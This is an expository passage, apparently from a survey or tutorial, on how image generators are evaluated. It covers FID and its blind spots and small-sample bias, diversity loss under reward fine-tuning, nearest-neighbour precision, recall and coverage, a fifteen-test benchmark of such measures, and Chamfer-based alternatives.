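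Poor accuracy is good evidence that something is wrong with a model, but high accuracy is weaker evidence that the model is right. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a model that had memorised the training set would match the accuracy of real data. A mixture of real images and noise would too, for the same reason that the noisy mixture in the last section still classified images well. The method also needs labels, and the experimenters chose how many images to generate per class. A model with Model C's fault could therefore pass if its two modes were two classes, because the model wouldn't set their proportions.

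Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, separate two quantities that this kind of test tends to merge. Quality is how well a classifier learns from generated data alone. Utility is the gain from adding generated data to existing real data, as a share of the gain from adding the same number of new real examples. They also measure how hard it is for a classifier to tell real from generated samples, and how well the two mix among each other's nearest neighbours.

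They tested the measures by damaging data on purpose. When they replaced more and more samples with copies of training examples, the neighbourhoods became better mixed because the copies matched real data exactly, but Utility fell because the copies added no new information. When they replaced the samples in each class with copies of one representative, all four measures fell, even though data with this fault can get a perfect Inception Score.

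FID rankings also conflicted with other scores for real generators. On CIFAR-10, a small StyleGAN2 ranked third by FID but had a Utility of 0.000 and mixed worst with real data. A transformer-based generator ranked fourth by FID but had the highest Quality and Utility. The results depend on the setting. On a set of clothing images, only one generator had any measurable Utility. In the controlled experiments, half of the runs with one type of classifier fell short of the study's Utility threshold, while none of the runs with another type did.

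### Raising a preference score

The argument at the start of this section now describes a common training method. Developers fine-tune image generators by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The training maximises the average reward of the model's own samples, E_P[r(x)], usually minus β times KL(P‖P₀), a penalty for moving away from the original model P₀. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the best solution:

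P*(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose the original model fits the data perfectly, so that P₀ = R, and people mildly prefer the right-hand mode, which gets a reward of 1 while the left gets 0. With β = 0.455, the factor exp(1/β) is 9, and the tuned model is almost exactly Model C. With β = 0.1, only about one sample in 22,000 comes from the left mode, so the tuned model is practically Model A. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single example with the highest reward.

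Training can also overshoot this optimum. The penalty acts only on images that the model currently produces, so once a kind of image stops appearing, nothing pushes the model to produce it again. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the problem to the reward, which rates each image without regard to the others.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, tuned with a reward called PickScore. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and measured recall (here, the share of the original model's range that the tuned model still covers) and the Vendi score (roughly, the effective number of distinct images).

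| | Reward | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 0.27 | 1.00 | 79 |
| after tuning | 0.59 | 0.20 | 37 |
| after tuning with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.29 | 44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, original | 0.17 | 1.00 | 73 |
| after tuning | 0.74 | 0.07 | 36 |
| after tuning with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.08 | 39 |

The reward more than doubled in every case, and the variety roughly halved. Liu and colleagues' method, which adds a bonus for differences between images, raised the older model's reward to 0.92, but the model's recall was still only 0.30.

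Some of the lost variety may not matter, since the original model also produces bad pictures that nobody wants. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this with 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting, so a model that returns the same look each time is failing to follow instructions. They tuned FLUX, another text-to-image model, on a human-preference score called HPS-v2.1. One standard method, Flow-GRPO, raised the score from 0.310 to 0.367.

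Their measure of style coverage matches each generated painting to the most similar real one in an art collection, then estimates what share of the collection the model would eventually reach, relative to real paintings. That share fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Generated faces also became more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.280 to 0.391.

People noticed the loss of variety when Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators sets of images from five models and asked which best reflected the requested variety. For lighting and colour, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%. A reward model trained to predict human preferences had favoured the Flow-GRPO version. The loss can be avoided. Chen and colleagues' own method, which corrects for the reward model's biases, raised both the preference score, to 0.343, and style coverage, to 0.253, though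 on a benchmark that they designed.

Language models show a similar pattern, though its meaning is more disputed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites studies in which training on example solutions made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. It also cites a study in which preference-tuned models were more diverse when only good outputs were counted.

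## What does the Fréchet Inception Distance miss?

The Inception Score uses no real images, so a model can beat the data on it while leaving much of the data out. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as an improvement, and it became the standard measure for image generators. It takes three steps:

1. Run the real images and a large set of generated ones, usually 50,000, through the Inception classifier. For each image, record the 2,048 numbers in the last layer before the labels. This is the image's embedding.
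2. Fit a Gaussian to each set of embeddings by computing its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_P‖² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_P − 2(Σ_R Σ_P)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the two means are, and the second measures how much the covariances differ. The total is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one Gaussian must move to turn it into the other. Lower is better, and zero means the two Gaussians have the same mean and covariance.

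Two distributions are equal only if they give the same average for every function in a sufficiently rich family. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance because these are the simplest to check. To test FID, they damaged photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and in one series replaced up to three quarters of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in every series, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved.

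### FID for the three faulty models

In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the data points of the running example serve as their own embeddings, the results are:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data R | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Model A (one mode missing) | 3 | 1 | 13.7 |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
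| Model C (wrong proportions) | 2.4 | 2.06 | 7.0 |
| Always outputs 3 | 3 | 0 | 19.0 |

Unlike the average of log R(x) in the last section, FID gives Model A, Model C and the generator that always outputs 3 much worse scores than the data. But Model B gets a perfect score because its mean and variance match the data's.

FID also barely changes when the missing mode is rare. If the left mode held 1% of the data instead of half, a model that dropped it would have an FID of only 0.03.

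### Different distributions with an FID of zero

Model B is an example of a general result, which Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, states for any measure that depends only on means and covariances and is zero when they agree. For every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the measure cannot tell them apart. The proof is short. If the data are not Gaussian, take the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, as we did with Model B. If they are Gaussian, flip a coin for each principal axis and move one standard deviation up or down it. (If Model B were the data, a generator that alternated between −3.16 and 3.16 would have an FID of zero.)

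In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a distribution on just 4,096 points, two for each of the 2,048 feature dimensions, that matches any given mean and covariance exactly. If each point were the embedding of some image, a generator that produced only those 4,096 images could reach an FID of zero. To get close to this, they started with 4,096 copies of a single image and changed the pixels of each copy to push its embedding towards one of the points. The FID fell to 11% of its initial value, although the copies still looked identical to a human viewer.

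In a stress test, Chen started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they got a better FID (24.7) than 512 real photographs outside the reference set (58.6). When Chen repeated the test with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0. The Kernel Inception Distance, a related measure, also failed to rate the noise as worse than the photographs, while Chen's own statistic, ZID, clearly separated the two sets.

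This gap overstates how much FID misses. With only 512 images, even real photographs score far from zero because of sampling error, which the next subsection explains. Chen also fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them, so they could match its accidental features too. A cleaner experiment compared real CIFAR-10 embeddings with an artificial two-humped distribution that had the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples, the artificial distribution had an FID of 24.5, and a second set of real embeddings had 24.3. Increasing the sample size to 25,000 lowered both scores, to 2.00 and 1.99, but did not separate them.

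FID can still detect many missing modes, because dropping a whole class usually shifts the mean. In another of Chen's experiments, with 200 samples from each distribution and false alarms limited to 5%, FID detected the loss of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes 93% of the time, more often than any other measure tested. When Chen instead moved every embedding 5% closer to the mean, FID detected the change only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

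### Bias at small sample sizes

FID computed from a finite sample is too high on average. The mean and spread of a sample never exactly equal those of the distribution, and FID squares the differences, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. In the running example, the FID between two separate sets of 100 points, both drawn from R, averages about 0.22.

The bias is much larger with 2,048 features. When Chen compared two sets of real CIFAR-10 embeddings, FID was 24.3 at 2,000 samples, 19.5 at 2,500 and 1.99 at 25,000. Multiplying each value by its sample size gives about 49,000, so the bias is inversely proportional to the sample size. An FID from 10,000 images is therefore not comparable with one from 50,000.

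Using the same N for every model would solve this if the bias were the same for all of them. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that it isn't. For large N,

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N

where K depends on the generator. They trained two GANs with identical architectures and plotted their FIDs against 1/N. One GAN was better at some sample sizes and the other at others. Repeating the calculation with fresh images doesn't expose the problem. At 50,000 images, FIDs between 4 and 15 varied from run to run by a standard deviation of only about 0.05, but every run had the same bias.

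Some of Chen's results suggest that the bias can favour models with too little variety. Shrinking real embeddings 10% towards their mean slightly improved their FID at 2,500 samples, from 19.50 to 19.43. Two finite samples never spread in exactly the same directions, and this mismatch raises FID less when one of them is narrower. Chen also compared mildly and severely collapsed sets, using 200 samples and 128 features, and FID was worse for the severely collapsed set in only 27 of 100 pairs.

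To correct the bias, Chong and Forsyth generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, fit a straight line to the values against 1/N, and extend it to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to unlimited images. When they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, the prediction agreed closely with the measured value. The method removes most of the bias from the generated sample, but it does not correct sampling error in the real images, which it treats as fixed. It also does not fix the blind spot or test whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

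The same model can also get very different FIDs depending on which software library shrinks the images before Inception processes them. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common libraries do this in different and often incorrect ways, and released a standard implementation in response.

### Dependence on ImageNet classes

Using FID assumes that two images with similar Inception embeddings look similar to people. But the network learned its features by sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes, and only one linear step separates the embedding from the class scores. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) mapped which parts of a generated image affect FID most. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and in generated portraits the most influential regions were usually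 outside the face, where the classifier had found something like a seat belt, a bow tie or an oboe.

They then tested how far FID would fall if only these classes matched better. They generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2, a GAN, and adjusted a weight for each until the weighted mean and covariance were as close as possible to those of real portraits. They then drew 50,000 of the portraits with probability proportional to weight. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 without any change to the generator, a drop that would normally count as a breakthrough. On photographs of places, the same procedure cut FID from 12.96 to 3.59. The portraits with the highest and lowest weights had visible flaws about equally often.

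Reweighting probably improves the fit slightly by correcting proportions, as it would for Model C, even if no single picture looks better. But nearly all of the gain in FID was specific to ImageNet-like features. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the same Fréchet distance on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4% for the portraits and 11% for the places.

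A model can also improve its FID by accident, without producing better images. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator contains a network already trained on ImageNet, so training rewards the generator for reproducing ImageNet features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had about the same FID, and Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted. The CLIP-based distance favoured StyleGAN2, as people had in an earlier study. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for following a single training run or tuning a model's settings, but it can mislead when models differ in architecture or training method.

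FID can underrate diffusion models. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether single images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 answers about 41 models. Diffusion models fooled people most often on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and pictures of bedrooms, and did about as well as GANs on faces, but the GANs often had lower (better) FIDs.

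FID is meant to measure variety as well as realism, so the diffusion models might have deserved their worse scores if their images had been less varied. Stein and colleagues checked this with separate diversity measures and concluded that variety did not explain the difference. The disagreement with human judgments went away when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images. They also tested CLIP, which they found concentrates on an image's main objects, and preferred DINOv2 because its features reflect the whole scene as well. These results show that a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings follows human judgments of realism, but they don't show that it detects missing modes, because people who judge one image at a time can't tell whether a mode is missing.

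### Generators that beat real photographs

By 2026, leading image generators had better FIDs on ImageNet than real photographs. The usual reference is ImageNet's training set, and 50,000 real images from the validation set have an FID of 1.68 against it. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated recent generators in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* and found several below that value. They then computed the Fréchet distance with six networks, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2. Since the distances have different scales, they divided each by the distance for the validation images and averaged the six ratios. The validation images score 1 on this average, and a model that scores 2 is on average twice as far from the training set as they are.

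| | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Drift-L | 1.43 | 10.51 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained further on Inception's distance | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained further on three networks' distances | 0.77 | 1.89 |

The first three generators score better than the real photographs on FID but are three to eleven times as far away on the average ratio. The two measures also rank REPA-E and BAR-L in opposite orders. When Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of images, people chose the real photographs more often than images from even the strongest generator in the study.

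The last two rows show what happens when developers optimise FID directly. This was impractical for a long time because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step uses perhaps a thousand. Yang and colleagues keep a running average of the mean and covariance over recent steps and adjust the generator using only the current batch. In one run with a smaller pMF model, FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22 while the average ratio worsened from 13.70 to 17.67. When they trained the same model on the distance computed with SigLIP, another network trained on images and captions, FID worsened to 7.71, but the ratio improved to 5.85 and objects in the pictures had better structure.

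The average ratio has limits, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on which networks are included, and each Fréchet distance in it still uses only means and covariances, so Model B would pass on all six if its embeddings matched the data's means and covariances in every network. The ratio can also become a training target, since three of the six networks supplied the training signal in the last row. There is some evidence that the improvement carries over to other networks. Training the smaller model with those three also cut the CLIP ratio from 23.3 to 9.8, although CLIP was not used in training.

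### Replacements for FID

Other proposals replace the Fréchet distance itself. CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on CLIP embeddings. MMD compares the average similarity of pairs within the real images and within the generated images with the average similarity of pairs that contain one of each. With CMMD's similarity function and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical, so Model B would no longer get a perfect score. The user has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can hide differences. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the sample size. A later section explains MMD in detail.

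The sliced Wasserstein distance does not require choosing a similarity function. It projects all embeddings onto a line in a random direction, sorts the real and the generated points along that line, and averages the squared differences between points of the same rank. It repeats this for hundreds of directions and takes the mean. The running example has only one direction, and with unlimited samples the results are about 14 for Model A, 10 for Model C and 1.2 for Model B. B's fault now increases its distance, but B still scores far better than C because correcting C requires moving about 40% of the points six units, from one mode to the other, while B's misplaced points need to move only a short distance.

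Berthet and colleagues' MIND applies this distance to Inception embeddings. It reliably distinguished real from generated images with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000, and MIND was over a hundred times faster to compute. MIND needs fewer samples mainly because of the projections. A variant that projects the embeddings but compares only means and standard deviations on each line did about as well at ranking five stages of a training run. MIND was also harder to manipulate than FID or MMD, but not immune. In the experiment with 4,096 copies of one image, it fell to 31% of its initial value, compared with 11% for FID and 12% for MMD.

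Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, computed the sliced distance on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, which lets us separate the effect of the embedding from that of the distance. They correlated each measure with human ratings of photographs that had been blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, and separately with human ratings of images from ten text-to-image generators. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the groups of images exactly as people do.

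| Distance | Embedding | Degraded photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet (FID) | Inception | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| MMD (CMMD) | CLIP | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| MMD | DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | DINOv2 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

For generated images, changing the distance while keeping the same embedding made almost no difference, and FID's correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. For degraded photographs, FID did best of the five. The sliced distance had other advantages, such as more consistent results across kinds of image, from faces to chest X-rays. But no distance can recover what an embedding leaves out, just as the Inception Score could not detect a missing breed when the classifier labelled both breeds "dog". The ratings in this study also measure image quality, not whether any images are missing.

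Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, keep the Fréchet distance but break it into parts. The distance measures how far one Gaussian must be moved to match the other, so they can calculate how much of it comes from movement along any direction in the embedding space. The shares along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the FID. To name a direction, they use CLIP to find images that match opposing descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and check which contrasts align with that direction.

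They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the model takes more denoising steps, its FID against COCO, a set of everyday photographs, gets worse, but ImageReward, a score that predicts human preferences for single images, improves. Two thirds of the rise in FID lay along one direction, which corresponded mostly to simplicity of composition. COCO's photographs tend to show cluttered scenes, and with more steps the generated pictures moved further towards showing single objects. FID was therefore measuring a real difference from the data, while ImageReward, like the sample-quality scores of the last section, rated each picture separately.

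The breakdown can also reveal a loss of variety that hardly affects the total. Along a direction related to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the generated images had only 56% of the variance of the COCO photographs, but this direction contributed just 3.8% of the FID. The directions' labels are approximate, because the simplicity direction matched its description only moderately well and others matched less closely. The parts are computed from the same means and covariances as the total, so they are all zero for Model B.

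## Do precision and recall catch missing modes?

FID is a single distance, so it can show that a model differs from the data but not how. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits that had the same FID, 49. One produced clean digits but only some of the ten, and the other produced all ten badly. FID also stays the same if you swap the model and the data, so a model that misses one of two real modes can get the same FID as a model that adds a second mode to data with only one.

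Sajjadi and colleagues split the difference in two. Precision is the share of the model's output that could have come from the data, and recall is the share of the data that the model could have produced. Formally, a model P has precision α at recall β if there are distributions μ, ν_R and ν_P such that

R = β μ + (1 − β) ν_R

P = α μ + (1 − α) ν_P

Here μ is the part that the data distribution R and the model P share, ν_R is the part of R that the model misses, and ν_P is the part of P that does not match the data. For Model A, let μ be N(3, 1). Then μ makes up all of P and half of R, so A has 100% precision at 50% recall.

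Usually more than one split is possible. If the model and the data put different amounts of probability in the same place, one can call the difference an omission or an invention. The definition therefore gives a curve, with one point for every positive number λ:

α(λ) = ∫ min(λR(x), P(x)) dx  and  β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

The two ends of the curve already separate the three faulty models.

| | Recall at 100% precision | Precision at 100% recall |
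|---|---|---|
| Data R | 100% | 100% |
| Model A (one mode missing) | 50% | 0% |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | 0% | 38% |
| Model C (wrong proportions) | 56% | 20% |

The 38% for Model B means that 38% of its output amounts to a perfect copy of the data, and the rest is surplus. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) connects the curve to classification. If a classifier labels x as real whenever λR(x) exceeds P(x), then α(λ) is λ times the share of real examples it labels as generated, plus the share of generated examples it labels as real. A model that is easy to tell from the data therefore has a low curve.

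This assumes that R and P are known. To work from samples, Sajjadi and colleagues embed the real and generated images with Inception, group them together into 20 clusters, and use the fraction of each set that falls in a cluster as the set's probability for that cluster. This hides differences within a cluster. For example, with only two clusters, split at zero, Model B would appear to match the data perfectly.

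MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, does much the same for text. It embeds human-written and machine-written passages with a language model, clusters them, and compares the two sets of cluster shares. It also traces a curve, but does so by measuring the KL divergence of the human and machine distributions from each mixture of the two. The score is the area under this curve, between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A single number is convenient for ranking models, but it no longer separates missing modes from unrealistic samples, as the curve does. Like the previous method, MAUVE also can't detect differences within a cluster.

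### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, wanted two numbers instead of a curve. They went back to a simpler definition that depends only on the support of each distribution, the region where it has any probability at all. Precision is the chance that a generated image falls in the support of the data, and recall is the chance that a real image falls in the support of the model. They estimate the supports like this:

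1. Draw the same number of real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, and embed them with VGG-16, an image classifier.
2. Around each real embedding, draw a ball that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together, these balls approximate the support of the data.
3. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one ball.
4. For recall, draw the balls around the generated embeddings instead, and count the share of real embeddings inside them.

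The method showed differences that FID missed. Two versions of StyleGAN had almost the same FID, but one made good faces with less variety, while nearly all the faces from the other were distorted and its precision was much lower. BigGAN had good FIDs on ImageNet classes such as lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Images in these classes vary little, so missing much of the variation raises FID only slightly.

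The scores depend heavily on k, the number of neighbours. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored the same 10,000 generated images with different values of k and got a precision of 0.52 at k = 1, 0.78 at k = 3 and 0.95 at k = 10. Scores computed with different k are therefore not comparable.

### One outlier can hide a missing mode

The balls are large where samples are sparse, so one stray sample's ball can cover a huge region. Suppose one of 1,000 samples from Model A lands at −20. Its third-nearest neighbour is near 0, so its ball has a radius of about 20 and stretches from −40 to 0. That covers the whole left mode and raises A's recall from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the model still produces nothing there. A stray data point at 50 would inflate precision in the same way. Its ball would run from about 6 to 94, so a model that always output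 90 would get 100% precision.

*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme example of a generator that returns only the two training images that are farthest apart. With k = 1, the ball around each image extends to the other, so it contains the entire training set. Precision is 1, and recall is almost certainly 1 too.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found the problem in real generators. They set aside the most atypical images from StyleGAN, many of them distorted, and then gradually added them back. Recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms. They proposed two replacements, both of which use balls around the real points only. Write x₁ to x_N for the real embeddings, y₁ to y_M for the generated ones, and B_i for the ball around x_i:

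density = (1/kM) × the number of pairs (i, j) with y_j inside B_i

coverage = (1/N) × the number of balls B_i that contain at least one y_j

Density counts how many of the balls around real points each generated point falls in, so a point that is only inside one outlier's ball scores 1/k instead of 1. Coverage is the share of real points whose ball contains a generated point, so a stray generated point at −20, outside every ball, doesn't change it. In the StyleGAN test, the atypical images raised coverage by less than 2%.

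A perfect model has an expected coverage of about 1 − 1/2^k, where k is the number of nearest neighbors used. If the model's distribution matches the data's and the sample sizes are the same, each neighbor of a real point is equally likely to be real or generated. The real point is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbors are all real, which has a probability of about 1/2^k. With k = 5, expected coverage is therefore about 97% in any number of dimensions. Improved precision and recall have no such reference value. For two identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, Naeem and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67.

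The same argument works for a faulty model. If the model is q times as dense as the data near a real point, that point stays uncovered with probability of about 1/(1 + q)^k. For 1,000 samples from each distribution, with k = 3 for precision and recall and k = 5 for the others, the running example gives approximately:

| | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data R | 98% | 98% | 1.0 | 97% |
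| Model A (one mode missing) | 98% | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | 95% | 98% | 1.0 | 88% |
| Model C (wrong proportions) | 98% | 98% | 1.0 | 80% |

Recall and coverage both catch Model A. Model B scores almost perfectly on improved precision and recall, even though a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1. This is because about 23 of the 1,000 data points also fall there, and their balls are wide enough to fill most of the gap between the modes. Model C scores perfectly on both because 100 samples are enough for their balls to cover the left mode. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge that recall measures only the extent of a distribution. When they replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, which makes many images identical, recall went up slightly.

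Density doesn't separate any of the models from the data. The balls are larger where data are sparse, so in one dimension almost any point within the data's range lies in about k of them, which gives a density near 1. In many dimensions density can go far above 1. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, measured a density of nearly 1,000 for a 64-dimensional Gaussian that was too narrow. The density was that high because the Gaussian's samples lay inside almost every ball.

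Park and Kim also criticise coverage. If the real points are far apart and the generated ones bunch together, the same few generated points can lie in many real balls, which makes coverage too high. Their alternative, probabilistic precision and recall, gives every ball the same radius, 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour, so an outlier's ball is no larger than any other. It gives a point at distance d from a ball's centre a probability of 1 − d/radius of belonging to that ball, and combines these into the probability that the point belongs to at least one ball. When they added one outlier to the data and centred a faulty model on it, probabilistic precision was 0.006.

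### Fifteen checks for six pairs of measures

Measures like precision and recall come in pairs, one for fidelity and one for diversity. Each new pair fixed the faults its designers had in mind, but nobody knew whether it also avoided the other known faults. *Position*, by Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, collected the known failures into 15 artificial tests and ran six pairs through them. The correct behaviour for each test is clear in advance, and a program checks whether the average over ten runs passes.

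Two of the tests use the ten-mode mixture described in the first section and remove nine modes from the model. The first removes them one at a time, and the second shrinks them all together. To pass, a diversity measure must fall by at least 0.2 overall, and must already have fallen by 0.1 halfway through the first test or 95% of the way through the second. It must do this in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. A third test adds invented modes after the real ones, and a diversity measure should rise as the model gains real modes and then stay high. In the fourth test, which *Position* labels mode collapse, the model has the same fault as Model B.

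| Diversity measure | Modes vanish one at a time | Modes shrink together | Modes missing, then invented | One wide Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Coverage | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Symmetric recall | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Recall cover | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Integrated β-recall | fail | fail | fail | fail |

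(Symmetric recall is the smaller of improved recall and coverage. Recall cover ignores regions with very little probability. Integrated β-recall first trains a network to squeeze the data into a single ball.)

As the running example suggests, improved recall detects when modes vanish but not when they become rare. Naeem and colleagues had seen the same on handwritten digits, where recall did not reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of the images were zeros.

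The wide Gaussian is harder to interpret because it covers both modes but puts too few samples where the data are, so one could say that diversity is intact or that it has suffered. *Position* accepts either answer, provided the measure stays within 0.05 of constant or falls by at least 0.2. By the formula above, coverage in the one-dimensional version would drop from 97% to about 86%, which is too much for the first answer and too little for the second. All six fidelity measures passed this test, so a pair of measures can still reveal the fault. But the fault is easier to detect in this test than in Model B, because the test's Gaussian is wider than the data. A Gaussian with the same variance as the data, like Model B, would lower improved precision by only a few points.

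Some of the failures are close calls. When the model has ten modes and only five are real, half of its samples fall outside the real modes, and coverage should drop from 97% to 87%. That is almost exactly the largest drop the test allows, and coverage failed. The pass-or-fail results are therefore better evidence of what kind of fault a measure responds to than of which measure is best.

Other failures are more clear-cut. In one test, the model's mean differed from the data's by six standard deviations in a single dimension, while up to 1,000 other dimensions were identical. All twelve measures failed. Most of them rely on ordinary distances, where the many matching dimensions hide the difference in the one that doesn't match. The two that came closest to passing, integrated α-precision and β-recall, use a trained network.

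*Position* concludes that no current measure supports an absolute verdict, such as "this model is good", because the values don't have stable meanings. For example, the best possible integrated α-precision is about 0.5 with 64-dimensional data, but in fewer dimensions 0.5 indicates a bad model. To compare models, it advises picking measures that passed the tests relevant to the application and, if several remain, checking whether they agree. Where missing or invented modes matter, it recommends improved precision and both probabilistic measures.

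Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that toy distributions are unrealistic. They reply that only artificial data let them isolate one fault and know the right answer, and that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. I find the last point less convincing for any single test, since a fault that is easy to build may be rare in practice. The second objection is that particular tests may be irrelevant or flawed. They accept this, but every measure failed many tests, so each would still fail some if a few were removed. The third is that an imperfect measure can still be useful, and that reviewers might reject good new measures for failing a test. They agree, and say they don't require a measure to pass every test, only that users know which faults it misses.

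### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues attribute the problem to the balls themselves. A point is either inside a ball or outside it, so a generated point can be far from any real point and still count as realistic. They built a small example from the corners of two pentagons of different sizes, one with an extra point in the middle. The two sets are clearly different, but precision, recall, coverage and their symmetric versions are all 1, and the Fréchet distance is 0.

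Their alternative, proposed in November 2026, measures the distances directly. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated embedding to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real embedding to the nearest generated one. With larger k, both average over the k nearest embeddings. Lower is better for both. Outliers distort these metrics much less than they distort recall. For example, the stray sample at −20 wouldn't improve Model A's coverage, because the points of the missing mode are closer to A's other samples.

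Vashist and colleagues added increasing noise to 5,000 photographs. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 while Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. The noise was hard for precision and recall to detect because the reference set contained the original of every photograph, so each noisy copy probably started out inside its original's ball.

Vashist and colleagues tested whether Chamfer-Coverage detects modes that are missing or too rare. They used real ImageNet photographs in place of a model's output, so only the mix of classes was wrong.

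| Mix of classes | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 100 classes make up half of the images | 7.72 | 0.712 | 10.26 |
| 100 classes make up 90% of the images | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |
| Only 100 classes present | 35.46 | 0.362 | 12.99 |

Recall falls when classes are missing but not when they become rare, just as it did not fall for Model C. In the most uneven mix it rises slightly. Chamfer-Coverage worsens in both cases, as it should, but only slightly when classes are rare. Giving 100 classes half of the images changes it by less than 2%, while FID rises tenfold. The running example shows the same pattern. With 1,000 samples from each, Chamfer-Coverage is about 1.4 for Model A, about 0.02 for Model C and a little under 0.01 for fresh data. Model C's value shrinks to zero as the samples grow, because every real point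 will have a generated point near it. Chamfer distance therefore detects missing modes well, but FID is better at detecting wrong proportions.

Chamfer distance doesn't give an absolute verdict either. Two sets of 10,000 real ImageNet images are about 10.6 apart in both directions, not 0. Increasing one set to 50,000 lowers Chamfer-Coverage to 9.56, and replacing Inception with DINOv2 changes the scale to around 30. A value can be interpreted only by comparing it with the value for real images, using the same network and sample sizes. Vashist and colleagues also did not run the tests from *Position*. Chamfer distance would probably fail the test with a single bad dimension, since a gap of six standard deviations in that dimension, among 1,000 good ones, changes a typical distance by only about 1%.

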